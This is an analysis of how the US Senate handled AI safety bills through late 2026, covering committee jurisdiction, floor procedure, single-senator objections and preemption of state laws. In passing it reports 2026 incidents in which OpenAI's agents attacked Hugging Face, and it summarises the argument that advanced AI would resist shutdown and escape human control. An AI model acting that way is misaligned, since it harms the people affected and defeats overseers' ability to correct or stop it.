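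A more basic objection is that the case for existential risk rests on philosophy. The version made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky runs roughly as follows. Developers will build systems that are more capable than people and have goals somewhat different from ours. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut off, and people will be unable to stop a system cleverer than they are.

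Critics doubt every step of the argument for the risk. Omaar noted that the original scenarios had drawn much criticism and that their replacements were mostly informal. She also thought that calling AI "God-like" substituted religious drama for argument. Leach, following the linguist Emily Bender, holds that language models only predict text from patterns in their training data. If so, it isn't obvious why a larger model would develop goals.

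If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the overall probability is about 6%. Bourgon would call that unacceptably high, and most people would refuse to board a plane with a 6% chance of crashing. A skeptic can answer that the four numbers are invented, so their product isn't evidence. Both are right, which is why the philosophical argument alone has seldom been enough to decide the question for a legislator.

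Much of the catastrophic risk doesn't depend on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments, however. Amodei's bioweapons scenario requires only a knowledgeable model and a malicious person. The model doesn't need goals of its own or a deep understanding of biology. Doubts about Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore a much stronger argument against the Sanders–Casar ban than against the FRONTIER Act. The incidents of 2026 are also some evidence for the concern about loss of control, although OpenAI's agents showed no sign of trying to take over the world.

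### How senators' views changed

Senators' beliefs have to be inferred from their statements, which vary with the audience and how close an election is. Those statements suggest that the most interested senators changed their minds before the incidents of 2026. In May 2023 Blumenthal described unemployment as his worst nightmare. Two months later he was discussing extinction, and by September 2025 he and Hawley had written a bill that explicitly addressed loss of control and superintelligence. Hawley had included neither in his list of priorities in 2023.

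The senators with power over the schedule changed their positions later. Between 2023 and late 2026, Schumer went from speaking of "what guardrails, if any" to promising comprehensive legislation, and Ted Cruz went from opposing AI regulation to hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell's framework dates from October 2026. John Hickenlooper, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, wanted the next Democratic leader to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation". These later statements all followed the 2026 incidents and came close to an election in which AI was a major issue, so it's hard to separate conviction from political calculation. The difference may not matter much for a bill's prospects, at least while the subject stays popular.

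The change wasn't universal, since Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill in September. By late 2026, senators had incidents they could describe to voters, which they had lacked before. The change didn't follow from a new argument, because Bengio, Russell and Amodei had made the main points by July 2023, and the replies to them have changed little since.

### Whether senators know too little

People who follow technology often assume that Congress doesn't regulate AI because its members don't understand it. Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2023 that "lawmakers' basic lack of understanding" of AI had to be addressed before anyone regulated it (quoted in Omaar). Durbin offered a related explanation at the May hearing. He said of Congress's record on innovation and rapid change that "we're not designed for that", and added that the Senate's founders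 had meant it to slow things down.

Senators probably knew little about AI in 2023, and few used the forum on long-term risk to learn more. That lack of expertise is a reason to delegate technical judgments, but it isn't by itself a reason to do nothing. Most senators couldn't design an aircraft or a drug either, yet Congress regulates both by writing a general standard and leaving the technical judgments to an agency. The FRONTIER Act, with its licensed assessors, works this way.

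Senators might not have agreed even if they had known more. The 17 participants in the forum on long-term risk included some of the best-informed people in the world, and their estimates of the risk ranged from zero to well into the double digits. A senator who knew as much as they did would still have had to choose between them. Lack of knowledge probably had more effect on whom senators listened to than on whether they agreed. Leach cites the media scholar Nathan Schneider's warning that when people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, the companies that build it gain undue influence over the rules.

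The arguments for waiting explain better than ignorance does why senators who had heard warnings of extinction responded in 2023 and 2024 with research money and further study. The majority leader himself repeated the arguments about the speed of change and about China, and the roadmap's instructions to committees on AGI rest on the argument from uncertainty. These arguments explain 2025 less well, because Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would have collected the evidence that cautious senators said was missing, and it did not get a markup either.

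## How responsibility for AI is divided among Senate committees

Hawley and Blumenthal led the Judiciary subcommittee that held the "Oversight of AI" hearings, but their testing bill went to the Commerce Committee, where neither of them could schedule a vote. Some senators think the committee system is the problem, because AI falls to so many committees that none is responsible for it. In 2024, however, the Commerce Committee approved several bills on AI standards and testing without help from any other committee, and those bills later failed for other reasons.

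### How the Senate assigns a bill

Senate Rule XXV lists the subjects that belong to each committee, and Rule XVII sends a bill to the committee whose subject predominates in it. Oleszek (2021) explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that the predominant subject is generally the one the bill covers at greatest length. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes most referrals without floor discussion, and earlier referrals serve as precedents. Taxes are an exception, since even a little revenue language sends a bill to the Finance Committee. A bill that funded model testing with a tax on AI developers would therefore go to the Finance Committee instead of the Commerce Committee.

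Rule XXV doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so each part of AI safety goes to whichever committee has the nearest subject.

| Committee | Part of AI safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Research, technical standards and testing | The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill |
| Judiciary | Lawsuits and crimes | Prison terms for building a banned system |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Disaster planning | The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 |
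| Armed Services | The military's own AI | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee |
| Intelligence | Spying and foreign AI programs | A foreign service steals a model's weights |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Export controls | Limits on selling advanced chips to China |
| Energy and Natural Resources | The Energy Department's research laboratories | Scientists at a national laboratory test a model |

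These boundaries mostly follow subjects rather than agencies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to Commerce, even though it would have the Energy Department run the tests. The boundaries also restrict legislation more than investigation. In September 2026, Hawley told Sam Altman that a disaster management subcommittee he leads was investigating OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. That position let him investigate the incident but not hold a markup on his testing bill.

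A bill's sponsor has some influence over which committee receives it. A bill with 30 pages on testing and 10 on criminal penalties would probably go to Commerce, while a bill with the reverse proportions would probably go to Judiciary. A senator who faces a hostile committee chair can sometimes redraft a bill so that it goes to a committee with a friendlier chair, but this requires changing what the bill does.

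Broad bills are harder to assign to a committee. The Senate can refer a bill to two committees, either together or in turn, but this ordinarily takes unanimous consent. Since 1977 the two party leaders have also been able to propose such a referral by joint motion, but Oleszek found that as of 2021 they apparently never had. If one committee reports a bill that covers much of another committee's jurisdiction, the bill is likely to wait on the calendar until the committees settle their differences. A comprehensive AI bill might therefore need the cooperation of four or five committee chairs, even though only one of their committees formally has the bill.

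### What a chair controls

A committee chair decides which bills reach a vote, controls hearings, and usually holds the power to issue subpoenas, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The chair's choice of hearing topics and witnesses affects what the other members learn. A hearing on how to test frontier models and one on how to build data centers faster could both count as oversight of AI.

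Senate Rule XXVI lets committee members call a meeting when the chair refuses to. Three members can request a special meeting, and if the chair doesn't call one within three days, a majority of the committee can. But the chair's party has a majority on the committee, so some of its members would have to side with the other party against the chair, who schedules their bills.

Chairs also have a lot of influence over a bill's text. Before a markup, the chair often negotiates a substitute that replaces the whole bill as introduced, and members then offer amendments to it. The Senate Commerce Committee's (2024) results for its July 2024 markup list substitutes by Maria Cantwell, then the chair, and a Republican colleague for two of the AI bills, but senators such as Todd Young and Ed Markey offered substitutes for other bills that day.

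### The Commerce bills of 2024

The roadmap that Schumer's working group published in May 2024 left the legislation to the committees. The Commerce Committee then had to reschedule its markup several times, according to the news outlet Axios. It met on 31 July, just before the August recess in an election year. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) counted 33 bills and two nominations on the agenda, and the subjects included hotel fees, sea turtles and illegally caught red snapper. The committee approved ten bills about AI.

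The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, by Cantwell and Young, would have given the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Without a statute, a later president could close the institute or change its purpose. The bill would have required the institute to develop voluntary standards and guidelines, and to work with the national laboratories on facilities for evaluating AI models. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill.

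The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* went further, because it would have placed duties on companies. John Thune, who became the Senate's Republican leader a few months later, was its lead sponsor, joined by Amy Klobuchar and six other senators from both parties. NIST would have recommended safeguards to federal agencies for "high-impact" AI systems, and companies that deployed "critical-impact" systems would have had to assess their risks in detail. The duties depended mainly on how a company used a system, so they were better suited to AI that helps run a power grid than to a frontier model still in training.

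A third bill, the VET AI Act by John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have directed NIST to write specifications for outside evaluators who check how companies develop and test their systems. The three bills would have built up the expertise and testing methods that a stronger law would need, but none would have let the government stop a dangerous model. The Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) welcomed all three, along with a bill to expand access to AI research tools.

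The committee approved the three bills by voice vote, which doesn't record individual votes, but the research-tools bill, the CREATE AI Act, passed 19 to 7. Judging by these results, Thune's bill passed as easily as one on hazards from lithium-ion batteries.

Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, proposed a series of amendments to the Cantwell–Young bill. One would have removed the provision establishing the safety institute. Another would have prevented the president from regulating the AI sector without explicit authorization from Congress. Both failed, according to DLA Piper, but Transformer reported that several others passed, including one to prohibit federal agencies from telling developers to design AI "in an equitable way".

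It is less clear how many Republicans agreed with him. *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (Communications Daily, 2024) reports that the committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, to block an amendment rescinding President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Axios reports that no other senator supported an amendment that would have replaced the bill with a 10-year moratorium on the order and anything similar. If these were separate amendments, the other Republicans wanted to end Biden's order but not to throw out the bill, which several Republicans had sponsored.

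### Cruz's objections and the year-end failure

Explaining his opposition, Cruz told the committee that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". He said wealthy AI companies exaggerated the power of their products and then asked the government to save them from themselves. He also argued that China would be happy to watch Congress handicap American companies, so any legislation should be "incremental and targeted". He saw the Cantwell–Young bill as an extension of Biden's order, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes him as saying that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute".

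Cruz correctly said in July 2024 that nobody had seen an AI catastrophe, but the institute's job was to find out whether such dangers were real. Regulation can favor large companies, but the bill's guidelines were voluntary, so a small company could have ignored them. Cruz's best argument was that the guidelines might later become mandatory. Regulators sometimes turn voluntary standards into requirements, and Thune's bill would have had NIST send its recommendations to the agencies that write rules.

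Cantwell answered that the executive order wasn't "in any of the legislation before us today". Young offered to rename the bill and edit it to meet anyone's concerns. He claimed that nobody had ever made a substantive objection to it, but Cruz's concern about voluntary standards turning into regulation was one. Hickenlooper's office said it had made minor changes to the VET AI Act to address concerns.

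The sponsors had little time to get the bills through both chambers. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a law firm's summary of the markup, predicted that Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to must-pass year-end legislation. Schumer cosponsored the Cantwell–Young bill, as FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows. But according to Axios, Cruz objected to several of the AI measures lawmakers hoped to include, a few other Senate Republicans also held out, and the measures were left out of the year-end bills.

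In December Schumer told the Senate that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the November election. Johnson might have described the agreement differently, but the election gave Republicans more to gain by waiting. They were about to control the White House and both chambers, and Cruz was about to become chair. Any Republican who had accepted a compromise in October for fear of a worse alternative no longer had that reason to support it.

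The Democrats had also been slow. Cantwell didn't formally report the Cantwell–Young and Thune bills to the Senate until 18 December, 140 days after the committee approved them. That put them on the Senate's calendar just 16 days before the Congress ended and the bills lapsed. Reporting them earlier would have given Schumer more time to seek floor votes while Republicans were still unsure of winning the election, though it might not have saved the bills.

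The committee had approved Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act at the same July meeting. That bill lapsed too, but Cruz could schedule it again once he became chair.

### The committee under Cruz

In spring 2025, Cruz used one of his early hearings as chair, on "winning the AI race", to set out a different approach to AI. According to the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, he criticized audits, risk assessments and certification as a "busy-body bureaucracy" and called standards a "code word for regulation". Cantwell, now the senior Democrat, recalled that her bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck". Other senators still raised safety measures, and Hickenlooper spoke at length about independent auditing. Altman, who had recommended federal licensing to the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, now suggested that the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails itself.

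At that hearing Cruz promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products without following all the usual rules. He introduced it in September 2025 as the SANDBOX Act, the first bill in a broader AI framework, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver from federal regulations that obstruct its AI product, and could renew the waiver for up to 10 years in total. It would have to describe the product's risks and how it planned to reduce them.

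The SANDBOX Act is based on the view that existing federal rules are the main problem, and companies would have to justify being exempt from them, whereas a safety bill is meant to address the lack of rules for frontier models. Few federal regulations apply to the training of those models, so the waivers would matter more to a company selling an AI medical device than to one building a more powerful chatbot. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill went to the same committee later that month, after Cruz had already criticized testing requirements.

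Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn also reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act while Cruz was chair. By then the Trump administration had renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the new version of the bill would authorize it under that name, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Young had offered in 2024 to change the name. Even with the change, the sponsors still needed Cruz to schedule a markup.

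By September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Cruz had become willing to consider testing. "This is scary stuff," he said on a television talk show. He and Klobuchar said they hoped to make progress on a bill that would have developers work with government experts to test their models. The committee he chaired was still responsible for testing, under the same rules.

### Proposals for a single AI committee

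The 2026 incidents also led senators to propose a new committee. On 9 September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Thune and Schumer to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, MeriTalk, 2026) quotes Luján's argument that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". It affects national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and employment. Luján also wrote that the incidents showed AI was "no longer a theoretical concern", in contrast to what Cruz had told the Commerce Committee two years earlier.

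In November, Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to both candidates for Democratic leader while withholding his endorsement. Van Hollen supported the idea but spoke of a joint committee, with members from both chambers, because AI "covers so many different areas". Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted "to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, didn't endorse it either. Schumer, who won the contest, hadn't said where he stood, though his spokeswoman said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. AP reported that lawmakers hadn't decided as of 4 December.

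Existing committees in the House had already resisted a select committee on AI. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, who was pushing for one, told Axios (2025) that they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away". According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November 2026 that some of the Democrats about to lead House committees were lobbying against a select panel for the same reason. AI is likely to be one of the busiest and most visible subjects of the next Congress, so these incoming chairs had an interest in keeping jurisdiction over it.

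A new committee's effect would depend on whether it could report bills. According to Oleszek, most select committees are temporary and don't receive that power. The four existing joint committees don't have it either. Luján said his committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones by holding hearings, coordinating their work and making recommendations. Such a committee could write a safety bill, but the parliamentarian would still send it to Commerce, whose chair could leave it off the schedule. Hindustan Times notes that earlier attempts to organize AI policy through new bodies had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

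The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence shows how a permanent committee on AI could work. Before 1976, several committees shared oversight of the intelligence agencies, and none watched the agencies closely. An investigation led by Senator Frank Church then found that the agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to assassinate foreign leaders. In response, the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent committee with the power to handle intelligence legislation.

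The older committees kept part of their authority. When one of them reports a bill that includes intelligence matters, the Intelligence Committee can ask to receive it next, and other committees can do the same with the Intelligence Committee's bills. The Senate also reserved some of the Intelligence Committee's seats for members of four older committees.

An AI committee could use the same arrangement, but it would be harder to set up. The Intelligence Committee has a fairly definite set of agencies to oversee, while AI appears in products that most other committees already regulate. The Senate would have to decide whether an AI system that reads X-rays belonged to the new committee or to the one on health. A narrower mandate covering only catastrophic risk from frontier models would avoid many of these disputes and leave employment, deepfakes and data centers to the existing committees.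 Neither of the September requests included such a mandate. Shared referrals also give opponents a second committee in which to delay a bill.

### Whether jurisdiction or the chair matters more

The 2024 bills failed because Cruz and some other Republicans kept them out of year-end legislation, not because jurisdiction was divided. Five months earlier, the Commerce Committee had been able to approve rules on AI standards, evaluation and risk assessment by itself, even though the Cantwell–Young bill involved Energy Department laboratories.

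The committee's record from 2024 to 2026 suggests that its leaders' preferences mattered more than its jurisdiction, which stayed the same throughout. Under Cantwell, the committee approved three bills on testing and risk. Under Cruz, it held no markup on a bipartisan testing bill, and Cruz began working on a testing proposal only after his view of the danger had changed. Other things also changed, including the president and the public mood, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to Cruz. A different Republican chair might also have hesitated to advance rules that the Trump administration opposed.

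The chair's support does not guarantee that a bill will pass. In 2024 Commerce chair Maria Cantwell and the majority leader both put their names to the Cantwell–Young bill, but it failed because the senior Republican on the committee opposed it. Cantwell is likely to chair the committee again in January 2027, but a safety bill will probably still need support from the committee's Republicans to pass quickly or be attached to a larger bill.

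Divided jurisdiction better explains the lack of a comprehensive bill. Schumer's working group was supposed to overcome the division, but it split the work among the committees again. The division also separated the senators who knew most about catastrophic risk from the committee that handled testing. But it let sponsors approach more than one committee chair. In 2022, for example, Rob Portman and Gary Peters used the Homeland Security Committee, rather than Commerce, to start a bill on catastrophic risk that became law.

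Neither explanation accounts for the Judiciary Committee's record in 2023 and 2024. The committee could have taken up liability for AI developers. Its chair, Dick Durbin, had supported the idea of a federal AI agency, and one of its subcommittees had heard the warnings about extinction directly. Durbin did not introduce a bill on developer liability until September 2025, when he was no longer chair.

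## Floor time and the objection of a single senator

A senator whose bill is stuck in committee can ask the full Senate to pass it on the spot. John Kennedy and Mark Warner both tried this with AI safety bills in September 2026, and each time one senator's objection blocked the bill. The Senate could still have taken up either bill by a slower route, but that takes days of floor time, which the majority leader controls.

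### How the leader controls the schedule

The Senate's rules give the majority leader less formal power than his reputation suggests. His main advantage is a precedent from the 1930s that the presiding officer calls on him first when several senators want to speak at once, which lets him propose the next piece of business before anyone else. The other senators could vote his proposals down, but members of his party seldom do, partly because they need him to schedule their own bills.

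Under Rule XIV, a senator can put a new bill directly on the calendar without a committee's approval. A sponsor who did this would avoid a hostile committee chair but would then have to wait for the majority leader to bring the bill to the floor.

For most bills the leader relies on unanimous consent. His staff and the minority leader's staff first send senators' offices a message, known as a hotline, asking whether anyone objects to passing the bill. If nobody does, the Senate can pass it in under a minute in a nearly empty chamber. A senator who does object has in effect placed a hold. The leader respects holds because the senator could otherwise come to the floor and object in person, and the leader would have to use the slow route anyway.

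Unanimous consent works best for small, local bills. According to a transcript on Congress.wiki (2026), a senator argued on 29 April 2026 for letting the city of Paducah, Kentucky, transfer about three and a half acres to a Boys & Girls Club, and said this was how "a unanimous consent request should be used". A senator also complained that day that Rand Paul's hold was blocking a bill that 99 senators supported.

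Longer bills can also pass this way if a committee has settled the disputes first. Also on 29 April, the Senate passed a bill from Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee by unanimous consent, according to the bill-tracking site Legilist (2026). The committee had received that bill on 6 October 2025, a week after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, and approved it 15 days later. The testing bill went to the same committee, which did not mark it up.

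Unanimous consent is much less likely for a bill that puts requirements on a powerful industry. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a safety bill, the probability that nobody objected would be about 13%.

### The arithmetic of a contested bill

After an objection, the leader needs cloture. Under Rule XXII, at least 16 senators must sign a motion to end debate, and the Senate votes on it on the second day of session after they file it. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Even if the motion succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours before the next vote, and the Senate can't turn to other business during that time without consent.

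Opponents can make the leader do this twice, because senators may debate at length both whether to take up a bill and whether to pass it. The schedule below assumes that the Senate sits for 10 hours a day and that opponents use all their time.

| Day of session | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The leader moves to take up the bill and files for cloture on that motion |
| 2 | Waiting day |
| 3 | First cloture vote; 30 hours begin |
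| 5 | The Senate votes to take up the bill; the leader files for cloture on the bill itself |
| 6 | Waiting day |
| 7 | Second cloture vote; another 30 hours begin |
| 9 | Final vote |

If the Senate met on 160 days a year, nine days would be about 6% of that time. Sponsors often replace a bill's original text with a negotiated substitute, and ending debate on the substitute can add a third 30-hour period, bringing the total to 12 days.

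The process is usually shorter, because opponents also want to leave and often agree to a fixed time for the vote. Rule XXII also has a shortcut for bipartisan bills. If both party leaders and seven more senators from each side sign the first cloture motion, the Senate votes on it the next day and skips the first 30 hours, which would cut the nine days to six. But even popular bills can be slow. Senators were still working through amendments to Shelley Moore Capito's permitting bill nine days after they voted to advance it.

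### What the Senate spent its time on

The leader can be more certain that time spent on a nomination will produce a result. A simple majority can end debate on a nomination, and for most posts the Senate then allows only two more hours. According to Legilist, the Senate took up a resolution on the executive calendar, which is for nominations and treaties, on Monday 27 July 2026. It voted 50 to 45 on Wednesday to end debate, which would have been too few votes for a bill, and agreed to hold the final vote on Thursday.

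Nominations still took up much of 2025 because Democrats contested so many of them. On 10 September a Republican speaker, quoted in the Congressional Record, complained about delays to nominees whom even Democrats backed. He said 62 of the 139 civilian nominees confirmed so far had received some Democratic support. Republicans changed the Senate's practice that autumn so that one series of votes could confirm dozens of nominees at once.

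That change should have left more time for other business in 2026. The Congressional Record for 2025 includes a recorded vote numbered 635, so senators voted at least 53 times a month on average. By 29 July 2026 they had voted 214 times, or about 31 times a month. Votes are a crude measure of floor time, since one may follow five minutes of debate and another five days. But these figures provide no evidence that the floor was more crowded in 2026, when AI safety became prominent.

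Leaders can't put off spending bills for long, because parts of the government close without them. On 15 October 2025, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, moved to repeat a cloture vote on whether to take up a stopgap spending bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2026* (2025). The Congressional Record (2025) shows that on 28 October the Senate had still not decided whether to take it up. The following March, nearly six months into the fiscal year, John Thune moved to take up that year's funding for the Department of Homeland Security and told the Senate, "Enough is enough," according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026).

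The annual defense bill also gets floor time because leaders of both parties treat it as a bill that must pass. The Senate was considering it in September 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, and passed the defense bill in October.

Leaders also find time for bills that Congress doesn't have to pass. In September 2026 Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race for reelection, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would have state regulators consider making data centers and other large electricity users pay for the grid upgrades they need. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Energy Committee, proposed passing his own bill instead, and Ohio's other senator objected to that.

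Husted's bill got a second chance within weeks, when Thune gave it one of the last votes before the election. On 30 September it failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 needed for cloture, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Thune also scheduled a vote on a bill to bar members of Congress from buying individual stocks, which also fell short of 60. Republicans expected some benefit even from losing, because they could tell voters that Democrats had blocked popular bills.

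### The requests of 16 and 29 September

Kennedy's bill would require developers to build in a way to shut down an advanced model. He asked for unanimous consent because he didn't expect the ordinary process to produce an AI law. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (Fox News, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. He told Everett and Gold he wasn't sure whether anyone would object to his bill.

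Stanciuc reported that Kennedy planned to introduce the bill on 16 September, the same day he asked the Senate to pass it, so no committee would have had time to examine it. On the floor, Kennedy warned that an AI system able to improve itself might escape effective human control, and said he wanted to balance innovation with public safety.

Paul answered that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis", according to Anews. He proposed a study committee instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul objected, and the request failed.

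The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News. His objection to the procedure was reasonable, because it doesn't let senators debate and vote on amendments as they would in a markup. A committee could have addressed his worry about medical software by limiting the bill to models above a certain computing threshold, as other safety bills do. But Kennedy doubted that Congress would act without a push. He argued that lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", The New York Sun reported.

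On 29 September, just before senators left to campaign, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Belmore also reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the Internal Revenue Service. Republicans were therefore not simply refusing all of Warner's bills.

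Cruz had options that Paul lacked, because he chaired the Commerce Committee and was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled by the day of Warner's request, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them that he was frustrated and that he and Klobuchar had no bipartisan agreement yet, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He may have objected to Warner's bill because he disliked what it would do, wanted an AI law to come from his own committee, or thought it would undercut the talks.

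Neither bill would have become law that month even if nobody had objected. The House left in mid-September, canceling nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign. On the day of Warner's request, Speaker Mike Johnson was still offering "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Some coverage made the objections sound like decisions by the whole Senate. Anews reported that the Senate had blocked Kennedy's effort to fast-track his bill, and The New York Sun reported that Paul had "officially killed" it. But the Senate didn't vote, and the objection left the bill pending. Kennedy can ask again, or Thune can call up the bill, until the Congress ends on 3 January. CBS News was more accurate when it reported that Democrats had blocked the data-center bill, because 43 senators voted against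 advancing it and the Senate published their names.

The other 98 senators did not necessarily agree with Kennedy. Once Paul had objected, anyone else who disliked the bill could stay silent and avoid the blame. A failed request therefore shows that a bill has at least one opponent, but not how many.

### Speeches on AI risk

Senators can talk about AI on the floor without asking anyone to schedule a bill. The Senate regularly sets aside time for speeches on any subject, called morning business even in the afternoon. In one case in the Congressional Record, Paul asked for morning business after a vote on a nomination, with up to 10 minutes for each speaker.

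Sen. Mark R. Warner presented his framework for AI legislation in a floor speech on 21 July 2026. His priorities included responsible construction of AI infrastructure, competition and safety, and help for workers, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). Ten weeks later he returned to the floor to ask for consent to pass his safety bill.

Sanders gave his February 2026 speech on AI right after another senator spoke about immigration enforcement, according to the Congressional Record. In the first week of December, he returned to the subject and said AI development should be considered a national emergency, AP reported.

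Such speeches can attract press coverage and persuade colleagues, but they are weak evidence of interest across the Senate. A senator who speaks in morning business takes little time from other business, so the leader doesn't have to decide whether AI matters more than a judicial nomination or a spending bill. The speeches also don't oblige anyone to answer, and Warner's and Sanders's didn't commit Thune to a vote.

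### How far scarce time explains the record

As of 4 December 2026, no standalone bill on catastrophic risk is known to have had a recorded vote on the Senate floor. The lame-duck markup that Cruz had mentioned apparently hadn't happened either, since AP's account that day describes bills and drafts in circulation but reports no committee vote.

A shortage of time can't fully explain this, even in the two busy weeks before the 2026 recess. If Thune had filed for cloture on Kennedy's bill on 17 September, the day after Paul objected, and the Senate had sat for 10 hours every weekday, the process would have ended by 29 September even if it had taken the full nine days. The bill would have displaced most of the Senate's other work, and Kennedy's remarks about his caucus suggest it would not have had 60 votes. But the same was probably true of the data-center bill, which Thune brought up anyway.

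Thune had political reasons for the difference. The data-center vote was likely to help an endangered Republican and embarrass Democrats. A vote on AI safety would have divided his own party, since Kennedy and Paul were already arguing about it in public, and might have annoyed a president who opposed regulation. The leader seems willing to spend nine days on a bill only when he wants it.

Congress has found time for large bipartisan bills when members wanted them. Solender gives three examples from 2021 and 2022: $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, $280 billion for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. He argues that the two parties now cooperate on this scale mostly during crises. Stanciuc quotes Warner making a similar point, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

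Floor time was scarcer at the end of 2024. The Commerce Committee reported its AI bills so late that Schumer, who then controlled the floor, would have had to give up other year-end business to spend nine days of session on one of them.

Two bills failed on two days in September 2026 because Paul and Cruz objected. Their objections show why sponsors of any binding safety law should plan for 60 votes and a week or more on the floor. But the objections explain very little about earlier years, when most safety bills never got close enough to the floor for one senator's objection to matter. They also don't explain why the Commerce Committee, which can hold a markup without unanimous consent, didn't vote on the testing bill.

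## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, spent much of 2025 trying to get Congress to override state AI laws, while his committee held no markup on the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, because federal law prevails when the two conflict. At first Cruz and his allies offered no federal safety rules in exchange. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would have replaced state laws with a federal duty to prevent catastrophes.

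### Why preemption became tied to safety

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily build one version for California and another for Texas. The strictest state's rules on training and testing can therefore govern the whole country, although only that state's voters elected the people who wrote them. This is the best argument for a single federal rule, and developers and their trade groups have repeatedly presented it to Congress.

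They also argue that complying with many different laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Few of the 131 laws concern frontier models, and those few apply to a handful of very large companies, which can afford to comply with several similar laws.

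Safety advocates have reason to want a federal law too, since it could cover every developer and draw on classified information about weapons. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing strong rules, developers will have no binding duties on catastrophic risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the first attempt was that "you can't preempt something with nothing" (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026).

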